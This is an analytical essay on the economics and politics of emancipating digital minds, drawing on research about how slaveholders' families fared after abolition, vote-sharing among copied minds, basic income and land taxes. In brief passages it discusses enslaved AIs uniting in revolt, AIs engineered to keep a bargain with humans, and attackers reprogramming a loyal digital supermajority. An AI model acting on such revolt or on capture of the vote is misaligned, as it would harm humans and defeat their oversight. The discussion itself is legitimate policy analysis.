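*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) follows white Southern families through three generations of census records. The 1860 census recorded household wealth, and a separate schedule listed slaveholders. The paper compares households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. What happened to equally rich landowners and merchants therefore shows roughly what would have happened to the slaveholders if they had owned something else.

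Matching the two lists was hard because many people shared a name or gave only initials. The 2019 version therefore used two methods. One linked individual households to the slaveholder schedule. The other sorted households by the number of people owned by others in the same county with the same surname, so a Barksdale, for example, would count as more likely to be a slaveholder than a Bentley. The 2019 version linked about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census, 350,000 sons to the 1900 census and 130,000 grandsons to the 1940 census.

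Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile. These losses include the effects of both the war and emancipation. In the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan said that slaveholders lost about 20% more than equally wealthy families, and that the largest slaveholders lost 50 to 70% more. The 2019 version instead compares large slaveholders with equally rich families that had owned one person, and reports that families that had owned 18 or more people held about 20% less wealth in 1870.

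By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had almost entirely recovered, and by 1940 their grandsons had fully caught up. The sons' figures are rougher than their fathers' because the census no longer recorded wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. The recovery was relative to other white Southerners, who had become much poorer than Northerners. The 2019 version found that, compared with equally rich Northern families, about a quarter of the fathers' losses remained among their sons in 1900 and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

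Ager and colleagues think the sons recovered largely through their connections. They tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders who had lost less, and relatives helped them into trade, textile mills and office jobs. Most families had also kept their land. Southern legislatures passed vagrancy laws and laws against luring workers away from their employers, which held down the wages planters paid the people they had once owned.

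Human owners of digital minds could count on much less of what helped slaveholders' families recover. The slaveholders' sons rebuilt their fortunes by working, which a human cannot do if his labour sells for less than he needs to live on. A legislature elected by digital minds would also be unlikely to pass laws to keep digital wages down. Boustan suggested that if some shock took half of Silicon Valley's wealth, the families there might recover through marriage, elite schools and friends who had lost less. That seems plausible if those friends still have good jobs to offer. Otherwise, the part of the precedent that carries over is that owners would keep their other property, as slaveholders kept their land.

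Compensation may matter more for families with fewer ways to recover. Ager and colleagues cite a study by Martins, Cilliers and Fourie of the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, which found that slaveholders who received less compensation for their losses had sons who died younger.

### What shareholders would lose

Suppose an AI company makes a steady profit of $100 billion a year, and $70 billion of that comes from digital minds it doesn't pay. At a discount rate of 5%, the company is worth $2 trillion. If the minds go free and keep the $70 billion, its value falls to $600 billion. Someone with $100,000 of its shares in a retirement account has $30,000 left.

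The loss depends on how the law frees the minds. Several Northern states ended slavery gradually, by freeing the children of enslaved people only after 25 to 30 years. A legislature could also free only newly built models, or let the company keep part of what the freed minds earn. The table shows the same company's loss under each method.

| How the minds become free | Owners lose | Company is worth |
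|---|---|---|
| At once, without payment | $1.4tn | $0.6tn |
| At once, but the company keeps 10% of the $70bn | $1.26tn | $0.74tn |
| New models are free, and existing ones work unpaid for three more years | $1.21tn | $0.79tn |
| All minds go free after 25 years | $0.41tn | $1.59tn |

Freeing only new models costs the owners almost as much as freeing every model immediately, because most of the share price depends on models the company hasn't built yet. Delaying freedom by 25 years saves the owners 70% of the value at stake, but a mind running at 100 times human speed would experience that delay as 2,500 years. If the law counted the 25 years in subjective time, the wait would last three calendar months and save the owners only about $17 billion.

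Lenders could lose money too. Before the Civil War, slaveholders often borrowed against the people they owned. In a collection of more than 8,000 mortgages from Louisiana, South Carolina and Virginia, 41% included enslaved people as collateral, and those loans raised 63% of the capital. Emancipation nearly destroyed the South's credit markets. If the AI company had borrowed $700 billion against its digital workforce, the remaining $600 billion would not cover its debts. The shareholders would get nothing, and the bondholders, who had chosen the safer investment, would lose $100 billion.

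The freed minds might not keep the $70 billion either. The company earns it partly because it controls how many copies run. If freed minds could copy themselves, their wages would fall toward their running costs. Their customers would then pay less, and owners of scarce chips, power stations and land would collect more rent. Humans who held those assets, directly or through pension funds, might recover part of what they lost on AI shares.

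### Would faster growth make up for it?

*AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that freeing AIs would eventually make humans better off. Workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to try hard or invent things, and owners may keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. Free AIs might take half of all resources, but if their freedom made the economy grow faster, it would eventually be more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The human half would then be worth more than the entire economy would have been if AIs had stayed owned.

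How long this takes depends on the difference in growth rates. If freedom adds five percentage points a year, then after about 14 years the economy is twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If it adds one point, that takes about 70 years. Shareholders in the example company keep 30% of their money, so they would need the economy to be 3.3 times as large. That takes about 24 years at five extra points and 120 years at one.

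The historical evidence points to smaller gains. The Windfall Trust cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86% and total GDP by nearly 18%. Half of an economy that has grown by 18% is 59% of the original economy. To make up the difference, freeing AIs would have to raise growth year after year, perhaps through inventions that owned AIs would not bother to make.

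Owners in the American South lost out even in the short run. Farm output per person fell by nearly 40% between 1860 and 1870, and land prices fell by 60% in the Deep South. The war did some of this damage, but Ager and colleagues attribute much of the fall in farm productivity to the end of gang labour, which freed people refused to go back to. Freed digital minds might also choose to work less, which would lower the value of land and buildings owned by humans.

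### Who would pay, and whom?

A human legislature could pay the owners, as Britain did. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and 40% of that, $2.8 trillion, would be enough to compensate the shareholders of two companies like the one in the example. Most of the compensation would only move money from humans who own few shares to humans who own many.

Other governments have made freed people pay. When Russia freed its serfs in 1861, it charged them for their land in instalments over a planned 49 years. After the revolution of 1905, the government ended the payments from 1907. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti, whose people had won their freedom by revolt, and made it promise 150 million francs to the former colonists. Digital minds would find such a debt very hard to escape. The interest on $1.4 trillion at 5% is $70 billion a year, exactly what they had been earning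 for the company. Paying full compensation on those terms would leave them no richer than before, even though they were legally free.

A digital electorate would probably refuse to compensate owners, and it could cancel a debt that a human legislature had agreed to. Britain's loan to compensate slave owners was outstanding for 180 years, which digital taxpayers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as 180,000 years of paying for their own freedom.

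A digital electorate might decide that owners owe the digital minds instead. At $70 billion a year, back pay for about eight and a half years of unpaid work would take everything the example company had left. The American precedent is the proposal to divide the plantations among the people who had worked them, known for its promise of "40 acres and a mule". Even Andrew Johnson, who became president in 1865 and was later very lenient toward the planters, at first talked about confiscating the large estates. By 1866 there was little chance of this happening, partly because freed people were a minority in the country and had little say in the decision. A digital majority with votes would not face that obstacle.

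Owners of digital minds would do better if emancipation happened while humans still wrote the laws. Southern slaveholders had their best chance of compensation before 1861 and didn't take it. Human shareholders might make the same mistake, since any settlement would cost them money while their shares were still worth $2 trillion.

### Was it ever property?

If nobody can rightly own a person, freeing one takes nothing from the owner. The American Anti-Slavery Society took this position when it was founded in 1833, the year Britain agreed to compensate its slave owners. It opposed paying planters and argued that any money should go to the slaves. Similarly, the law requires an honest buyer of a stolen car to give it back, and his complaint is against the seller. On this view, the shareholders' complaint is against the founders and early investors who sold them the shares.

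That remedy would be hard to use. The founders might have sold their shares decades earlier, and the shareholders on the day of emancipation would include nurses and bus drivers whose pension funds had bought the shares automatically. They would have broken no law, and few would have chosen to own anyone. They would also have had much less reason than slaveholders to know they were doing wrong. A slaveholder could see that the people he owned wanted to leave, whereas researchers still disagree about whether a digital mind could have experiences at all. The company would also have built the minds at great expense rather than kidnapping them.

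The case for compensating savers weakens as the evidence about digital minds gets stronger. Someone who bought shares when AI systems had no lasting goals has a good claim, but someone who bought after thousands of digital minds had sued for their freedom was betting that they would lose. A government could also support savers left poor without paying anyone for the loss of a mind, which would relieve most of the hardship and leave open whether owners are owed compensation.

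In the United States, whether shareholders were compensated for freed digital minds might depend on whether the law called those minds slaves. If a court held that owned digital minds were slaves, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery would free them, and section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment could then block every claim for compensation. If Congress freed them without calling them slaves, shareholders could argue that the government had taken their property and owed them its value under the Fifth Amendment. No court has considered either argument.

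### Repaying the cost of training

If AIs had a right to their wages, companies would need another way to recover the cost of training. Assadi suggests that they build AIs that want to pay it back. He expects companies would then work harder on alignment, because only an aligned AI, one that wants what its makers intend, would choose to send them money. A company that couldn't align its AI would lose its investment, so it would have a reason not to build the AI.

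Filan objected that a company able to make its AIs hand over their wages could make them do anything else it wanted, and humans would then hardly need property rights to protect them. Assadi replied that early AIs will probably be easy to align, but that values will drift as companies and AIs make and copy new models, so human safety could rest on alignment at first and on property law later. Filan was more convinced by the compromise Assadi suggested for companies that doubted their AIs would pay, in which the maker keeps a stake of less than 100% in what the AI earns.

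Repayment would protect the people who funded the training but do little for later shareholders. If the digital minds in the example cost $10 billion to train, they would pay that off in under two months at $70 billion a year. The income would then stop, although the later shareholders had paid for it to last forever. Gradual emancipation in the Northern states was much more generous to owners, because by the age of 25 or 30 the children had long since repaid the cost of raising them.

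Voluntary repayment may also die out. If competition pushes wages close to running costs, an AI that gives part of its income to its maker has less left to spend on chips and copies than one that keeps everything. After many rounds of copying, most AIs would descend from ones that didn't pay. An enforceable debt would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much each copy owes. Splitting a $10 billion debt among a million copies would leave each owing $10,000, while charging each copy the full amount would keep all of them in debt permanently.

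### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators want to rule out emancipation in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The ban on leadership matters because an AI that ran a company could control property through it without owning any. Signal Ohio reported that the bill would also make developers responsible for any harm their systems cause.

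Fox News reports that the sponsor of Ohio's House Bill 469, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines. He and two other supporters testified at hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*. The bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

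These laws would protect shareholders for a while. A state law can't stop Congress or a federal court from recognizing digital minds as persons, and a later legislature can repeal it. American law has reversed itself on this kind of question before. The Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment made them citizens eleven years later. The laws could still help savers seeking compensation, since someone who bought AI shares after a state declared AIs nonsentient could argue that he had relied on that declaration.

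Assadi thinks that denying rights to AIs could put humans in physical danger, because AIs that are all enslaved have an obvious reason to unite against their owners. He points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing. Spartacus's rebels crucified Roman captives in the Third Servile War, and Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained there in 1804. Emancipation without compensation would cost the shareholders in the example 70% of their money. A ban on emancipation might protect that money, but it would make the owned minds more likely to rebel, and everyone would bear that risk, including humans who own no shares.

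## Votes for copied minds: shared income and the wider franchise

Freed digital minds could keep their wages, but humans would still write the tax code until digital minds could vote. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could then take control of public spending and property law under principles that most democracies already accept. Under these principles, citizens have equal votes, receive state benefits without discrimination, and may have as many children as they like. This works for humans because a child takes about two decades to reach voting age. A digital mind that could pay for the chips could make a million adult copies of itself in an afternoon, and each copy would have the same claim to a vote and benefits as the original.

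The law professor Ryan Calo suggests in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which Shulman and Bostrom cite on this point, that a self-aware machine might claim the right to have offspring, which it can do only by copying itself. The copies would then claim the right to vote. A state that granted both claims would give control of its government to whoever copies fastest, so it has to refuse one of them.

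A political party, a company or a human billionaire could also order copies of a digital mind to gain votes. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the "one person, one vote" rule or regulate the creation of minds.

### Splitting votes and limiting copies

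Shulman and Bostrom test such restrictions by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most duplicates. The possible rules they mention include making creators share their own vote with their copies, having the state ration permits to reproduce, and requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.

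Under vote-sharing, a digital mind shares its one vote with its copies, so copying adds no votes. Suppose 8 billion humans and 1 billion digital minds have one vote each on the day the rule takes effect. Digital minds hold 11% of the votes, and they still hold 11% after each has made a thousand copies of itself.

A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among emulations on the forum LessWrong, proposed applying the rule to everyone, so that any parent, electronic or human, would split its vote with its child. This would disadvantage humans because they die. If each parent gives half a vote to one child, and the other half disappears when the parent dies, human voting power halves every generation, while digital minds that never die keep all of theirs. To prevent this, the law would have to let people leave their votes to their heirs.

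Officials would also have to decide what counts as a copy. A company could train a new model from scratch, or alter an old one until it no longer counted as the same mind, and claim a full vote for it. Some contributors suggested giving a copy its own vote once its views had drifted from the original's. Others replied that any required amount of drift would be easy to fake, and that people who wanted loyal voters would build minds that never changed their politics.

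Another idea in the thread was a waiting period, since human parents also wait 18 years before their children can vote. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as 18,000 years without a vote. If the law counted subjective years instead, the wait would last less than a calendar week. A mind running at ten times human speed would experience a government's four-year term as 40 years, and one contributor asked whether such a mind should have ten votes. Another pointed out that speed costs money, so the rule would give more power to the rich.

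Requiring anyone who creates a digital mind to post a bond for its upkeep would protect public funds better than it would protect elections. Suppose a digital mind costs $25 a year to run. At 5% interest, a $500 bond would cover that cost forever, so someone with $4 trillion could create as many voters as there are humans without costing taxpayers anything.

Quotas on copying could protect both shared income and the wider franchise, but only if the government can find illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would remove much of the reason to make them. Critics in the LessWrong thread compared this to enforcing copyright on people. They expected it to produce either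 a large class of copies with no vote or an underground population that the police would have to suppress.

Humans would have to pass whatever rule they chose while they still had the votes, and later legislatures would have to keep it. Digital minds might then be almost the whole population but hold only a small minority of the votes, and they might see the rule as unjust, as disenfranchised people usually have.

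### A basic income with 8 trillion new claimants

Suppose the economy produces $1,000 trillion a year and the government pays out a fifth of it, $200 trillion, as a universal basic income. Split among 8 billion humans, that is $25,000 each, but each payment falls as digital minds qualify for a share.

| Digital claimants | Yearly payment to each citizen |
|---|---|
| None | $25,000 |
| 8 billion | $12,500 |
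| 32 billion | $5,000 |
| 8 trillion | $25 |

A court could cut the payment to $25 without any vote, by ruling that the benefit law applies to all citizens, digital or biological. Humans with shares or land could live on those, but humans who depended on the basic income would starve. They would have little to sue for, because a basic income gives its recipients no ownership of the fund.

The new claimants would also enlarge the economy by working. But if a fifth of output goes to the basic income, each has to add $125,000 a year to output to cover a $25,000 payment, and a copy that adds $100 a year contributes only $20 toward it.

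Copying would probably continue until the payment was nearly worthless. At $25,000 a head, one copy's income would cover the running costs of 1,000 more copies, and each of those would then claim $25,000 of its own. A single digital mind could start this process if it was content to live at the minimum and wanted as many copies of itself as possible. Forty-three doublings would turn it into more than 8 trillion minds, though the supply of chips would slow the growth. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect an equal payment to fall below what a human needs, toward the subsistence level of a digital mind. A universal safety net would require limits on reproduction almost from the start.

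Paying according to need might not help humans either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then sustain 120 times as much digital life as human life, and a government trying to sustain as much life as possible would spend everything on digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that equal treatment can allow unequal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens can't claim, and few people regard this as discrimination against the non-disabled. A government could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive.

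In the example, this would be affordable. Paying every human $5,000 would take $40 trillion and leave $20 for each digital mind instead of $25. A digital majority would give up a fifth of its basic income to support 0.1% of the population. That's a lot to ask of voters living at subsistence, and much more than disability benefits cost most taxpayers. According to the same critique, Shulman and Bostrom offer little argument for their assumption that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. If digital minds were equally expensive, humans couldn't appeal to a special need, but a population of trillions would also be harder to sustain.

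### What the middle voter wants

The standard economic model of how voters set taxes comes from *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981). In this model, the government taxes all income at one rate and divides the revenue equally. People who earn less than the average get back more than they pay, so they want a tax, and people who earn more than the average want none. If voters are ranked by income, the one in the middle decides, because the rate he prefers would beat any other in a vote. As the economist Strulik summarizes it, a government that wants re-election will tax income to fund equal payments if this median voter earns less than the average.

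People work less when taxes are high, which holds the rate down. In a simplified version, let *m* be the average income, *y* the median voter's income and *t* the tax rate. Suppose the tax discourages enough activity that it raises only *t* − *t*²/2 of the average income per person. The median voter then ends up with (1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*, which is highest when *t* = 1 − *y*/*m*. A median voter who earns half the average therefore wants a 50% tax, and one who earns the average or more wants none.

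The table applies this to the $1,000 trillion economy with 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds. The average income is about $125 in every row.

| Who has the income | Median voter earns | Tax rate | What happens to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get $100,000 each and digital minds $25 | $25 | 80% | Income falls from $100,000 to about $20,000 |
| One digital mind in 1,000 gets $100,000, the others $25, and humans nothing | $25 | 80% | Receives about $60 a year |
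| Every digital mind gets $125 and humans nothing | $125 | 0% | Receives nothing |

The model predicts that the digital majority will take from humans if humans are rich owners among poor digital workers. The tax in that case raises a digital mind's income from $25 to about $65, so it would be very popular. In the second row, a digital elite has most of the income, and the model predicts that the digital poor will vote to tax it. Poor humans would get the same payment as everyone else, but $60 a year would support a mind that costs $25 to run, not a human. If digital minds all earned about the same, the model predicts that humans would get nothing, because the median voter would have no reason to vote for a tax.

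The limit on taxes in the model is also weaker when humans live on property. Tridimas and Winer note that the median voter is usually limited only by how the rich respond to taxation. A surgeon can retire early if taxes are too high, but a human who doesn't work has no hours to cut. He could consume his wealth or move it abroad. If he could do neither, the median voter in the first row would do best with a 100% tax.

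The vote-sharing rule would reverse the result in the first row. If 8 billion humans had one vote each and the 8 trillion digital minds shared 1 billion votes, the median voter would be a human with an income of $100,000 a year, 800 times the average, who would vote for no tax. The digital minds would then do most of the world's work without a basic income, which would give them a good reason to try to overturn the rule.

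### Do majorities tax the rich?

Real voters are less greedy than the model assumes. Meltzer and Richard (1983) tested their own theory and found support for it, but later work has mostly contradicted it. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* found little evidence, in data from the American states for 1979 to 1991, that greater income inequality led to more redistribution. Luo, Pickering and Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, acknowledge that the data often contradict this prediction.

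The source of the inequality may matter. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) finds that inequality due to differences in capital income is associated with smaller state governments, the opposite of what the simple model implies. If that pattern held for a digital majority, human owners would be safer than they appear in the table. But it might not hold, because American states risk losing rich residents to other states, whereas humans would have few places to go if digital majorities were everywhere.

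*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, offers a broader test by studying what happens when countries become democratic. As they explained on VoxEU, the usual democracy scores contain errors that can look like changes of regime, so they combined several sources to classify each of 184 countries as democratic or not in every year from 1960 (or independence, if later) to 2010. They also modelled how taxes and inequality were already changing.

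Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy had a large and robust positive effect on tax revenue as a share of GDP, but an ambiguous effect on inequality. Inequality tended to rise after democratization where land was very unequally held, industrialization was already well advanced, or the middle class was not much richer than the poor. The researchers suggest that the rich may capture a democracy, that its policies may favour the middle class, or that it may open up opportunities that benefit some previously excluded people much more than others.

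A human minority could hope to capture the political system, since it would start with money, lawyers and long experience of politics. But the countries in the data extended the vote to people who already lived there, often the poor neighbours of the rich. None added a thousand new voters for every old one, so the data can't show how long capture would last after such an expansion.

Direct votes on taxing the rich are closer to the question, and two recent ones favoured the owners. On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. The federal government would have received two-thirds of the money and the cantons one-third, all to be spent on climate policy, according to the Swiss government's *Initiative for a Future*. The vote was 78.3% against, on a turnout of 43%, and no canton had a majority in favour, according to Bloomberg Tax's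 *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025). A decade earlier, 71% had rejected a version with a 20% rate and a threshold of 2 million francs, according to Swissinfo's *Inheritance tax initiative roundly defeated*.

Very few of the people who voted against the 2025 tax would have paid it. The richest 1% of Swiss residents own 42% of private wealth, and surveys find that most Swiss dislike the growing gap. In Swissinfo's *Why calls to ‘tax the rich’ are loud, popular* (2025), the political scientist Patrick Emmenegger explains that supporters of such taxes tend to lose enthusiasm once they hear the other side, while opponents don't change their minds. Voters mostly fear that the rich will leave with their investments. The government warned that the tax could reduce revenue by up to 3.6 billion francs a year, although the economist Marius Brülhart estimated an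 effect between a loss of 700 million and a gain of 300 million. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter called the 50% rate "close to expropriation". The purpose of the tax may also have lost it support, since one critic in TRT World's *Don’t eat the rich* called it "completely ineffective" as climate policy.

California's billionaire tax reached the ballot in November 2026 as Proposition 40, and voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%. It was a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of every resident worth more than $1 billion. About 250 people would have paid it, and supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare, according to Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, less than 0.4% of the expected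 tax bill, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state teachers' union also opposed it, so spending alone does not explain the defeat.

The same California voters extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, and Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. A digital majority that behaved like Californians might leave human fortunes alone but take a good part of the income from them each year. That would only modestly reassure rentiers, who live on that income.

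The campaign against Proposition 40 also offers some evidence that voters fear being taxed next. Its advertisements claimed the tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. If this persuaded anyone, it was because most Californians who save for retirement could imagine that happening to them. Digital voters with no savings would find the argument much less frightening.

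Californians also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which amends the state constitution to ban new taxes on financial assets. The legislature can't override it, but another ballot measure can, and the union behind the billionaire tax has talked about trying again in 2028. Human owners could pass a similar clause while they still had the votes, but it would last only until a digital majority amended the constitution again.

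Copying would make close votes like these much easier to reverse. In an electorate of 10 million, a side that lost by 5.6 points could have won with 560,000 more voters. At the $500 bond from the earlier example, adding that many digital voters would cost $280 million, less than the billionaires spent.

Digital voters might also behave more like the voters in the Meltzer and Richard model than humans do. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who rely on advanced AI for advice would act more like the rational actors of economic theory, and that political disputes might then be more about conflicting interests and less about facts. A digital voter could work out in a moment whether a tax on humans would benefit the majority after accounting for any investment it drove away, whereas Swiss voters had to guess. An accurate answer would protect humans from a tax that hurt the majority, but advertising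 could no longer protect them from one that benefited it.

### Who has the better claim?

Digital voters could also believe that they deserved the money. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total well-being, seems to require giving it everything. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get more well-being from resources than humans do, are a more realistic version. They would cost less to support and run faster than humans, and they might also feel more intensely. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal helps it nearly as much, so evolution may have made human pain stronger than human pleasure. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human pain.

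Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simple utilitarianism would require people to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries once these exist, and to let humanity die out if it is no longer useful. Most ethical theories don't go that far. Many treat giving away your own property as generous but optional, and taking someone else's as wrong. But with a digital majority, equal votes and need-based benefits would direct most public money to the minds that could do the most with it, even if no one were converted to utilitarianism.

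The Effective Altruism Forum critique argues that this reasoning is confused, because outnumbering humans is not evidence that digital minds turn resources into well-being more efficiently. If a trillion digital minds each used resources as inefficiently as a human does, they would have no better claim per dollar than humans have, although their number would still matter in an election.

Humans could reply that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on much poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this defence because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. The argument would also cover many digital minds, since an AI that has worked in a town's hospital for years belongs to the town more than a stranger overseas does. If digital minds were the majority, they could use the same principle to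 favour one another.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%, is almost as good for total well-being as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Whether humans would do nearly as well as they hope depends entirely on the size of the economy. In the $1,000 trillion economy, 0.01% is $100 billion, or $12.50 a year for each human. The economy would have to be 2,000 times larger to provide $25,000 each, which would take about eleven more doublings. That would take less than a year at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, but more than 160 years at today's rate.

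A treaty that fixed the human share at 0.01% too early would therefore starve the people it was meant to protect unless it also guaranteed them a minimum income. According to the critique, Shulman and Bostrom also never explain why a very rich economy would leave humans 90% as well off as if they owned everything. Presumably they think extra money matters little to people who are already extremely rich. But Bostrom argued in an earlier paper that advanced technology might give humans expensive new ways to live better, in which case the missing 99.99% would be a real loss.

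The later *Propositions* is more generous to humans. Bostrom and Shulman consider several minimum shares and are less confident in the larger ones. They say everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life, and perhaps to a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. Together, 8 billion people would then get 0.0008% of the total. They also suggest that existing humanity might control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is a thousand times what the compromise gives it.

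### Voters built to keep the bargain

Any fixed share would depend on digital voters continuing to honour it. Shulman and Bostrom propose a friendly supermajority that could repeal the protections at any time but would want to keep them, and would pass that wish on when it designed later generations of minds.

Designing voters to agree with you looks like rigging an election. People would object to parents who genetically engineered children to be obedient, even though they accept parents who teach children to respect their elders. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. A child has a default nature that engineering would override, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences and might as well choose good ones. A child engineered to please her parents might also suffer because this conflicted with her deeper desires,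 while a digital mind might have no such conflict. They acknowledge that they can't fully settle the matter, and in the *Propositions* they warn that engineered consent is not enough to protect an AI. So a mind built to be content with 99.99% may be easier to defend than one built to be content with nothing.

Competition might gradually eliminate minds designed to share with humans, just as the last section's AIs that repaid their makers would lose ground to AIs that kept everything. But the disadvantage here is tiny. If sharing slowed a lineage's growth by 0.01%, a selfish lineage that started at the same size would need about 10,000 doublings to become twice as large as the sharing one. At one doubling a month, that would take more than 800 years.

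Tampering is a more immediate danger. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could reprogram a digital mind's goals electronically. An attacker with one copy could also test arguments and exploits on it in private until one worked, then use it on every copy. A supermajority made of copies of one loyal mind might therefore change sides all at once. Humans would be safer with protectors of many designs, though building them and checking each one's loyalty would cost more.

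## Taxes on land, resources and wealth

Digital voters who stopped honouring a bargain with humans could take their wealth through taxes, without seizing anything. They could tax land at the same rate for every owner, human or digital, and set the rate so high that only a data center could earn enough from a plot to pay it. An 80-square-metre flat has room for about thirty server racks, while a retired human living there earns nothing from the space. The legislature could also tax energy, or even matter, including the carbon in human bodies.

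If demand from digital minds raises the tax on a human's land, it will also raise the land's price, so the owner can sell and live on the proceeds. Farmers at the edge of growing cities have become rich this way for centuries. Whether humans could do the same under a digital majority depends mainly on the tax rate.

### What a land tax does to the price

Let *R* be the yearly rent on a plot of land, *r* the interest rate and *t* the yearly tax as a fraction of the land's price *P*. A buyer collects *R*, pays *tP* in tax and gives up the *rP* that the same money would earn in interest, so the most he will pay is the price at which *R* = *rP* + *tP*. The price is therefore *P* = *R*/(*r* + *t*). The table applies this to a plot that rents for $1 million a year when the interest rate is 5%.

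| Yearly tax on value | Price of the plot | Yearly tax bill | Owner keeps each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $0 | $1m |
| 1% | $16.7m | $167,000 | $833,000 |
| 5% | $10m | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 95% | $1m | $950,000 | $50,000 |

Suppose a retired couple owns the plot and has a house on it, and the plot would have rented for only $10,000 a year before data centers wanted it. With a 1% tax, their bill rises from about $1,700 to $167,000. They can't pay that from a pension, so they have to sell, but they get $16.7 million. With a 95% tax, they get $1 million, which is still more than the plot was worth before the boom.

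Other plots have become more expensive too. At 5% interest, $16.7 million brings in $833,000 a year, enough to rent back five-sixths of the land they sold. The $1 million brings in $50,000, enough for a twentieth. With interest rate *r* and tax rate *t*, the fraction they can rent back is *r*/(*r* + *t*), however high rents go. A low tax can force humans to move but leaves them rich, while a tax near 100% leaves them almost nothing to sell.

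The people who own land when the tax passes bear nearly all of it. A new 5% tax immediately cuts the price of the land from $20 million to $10 million, so they can't avoid the loss by selling the next day. The buyer loses nothing, because he pays $10 million and keeps $500,000 a year after tax, which is the usual 5% return. If humans owned most land when a digital majority passed the tax, they would in effect pay it for all future owners.

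The formula assumes constant rents. If buyers expect rents to grow at a rate *g*, the price becomes *R*/(*r* + *t* − *g*). With interest at 5% and rents growing at 4%, the untaxed plot is worth $100 million, and a 1% tax halves that price. Interest rates would probably rise in a fast-growing economy, so the gap between interest and rent growth might not narrow this much. If it did, a tax that looked low could take much of the owner's wealth.

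Rents might also fall. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another, such as land, in fixed supply. Suppose the price of the machine-made good falls by 90%. If people buy five times as much of it, they spend half as much on it and have more left to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy twenty times as much, their spending on it doubles and rents fall. Song used AI tools extensively to write the paper and tested the model only on simulated data. The model leaves out the land that machines occupy, so it probably understates how much data centers and solar farms would raise rents.

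### Henry George's single tax

Digital minds could support a heavy land tax without wanting to hurt humans. Around 1870, in the hills near Oakland, California, the journalist Henry George asked a stranger what land cost there. The stranger said a man nearby would sell land with nothing on it but grazing cows for $1,000 an acre. Buyers expected settlers to arrive, and George realized that the owner would get rich from the work of people who hadn't come yet. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he proposed replacing all other taxes with a single tax on the value of land, excluding buildings.

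The economic argument for a land tax is strong because taxing bare land can't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing buildings discourages people from building. According to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, economists from Milton Friedman to Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed a land tax for this reason. George wanted to tax the full value of land so that nobody could profit by holding it and waiting for the price to rise. He expected speculators to sell to people who would use the land.

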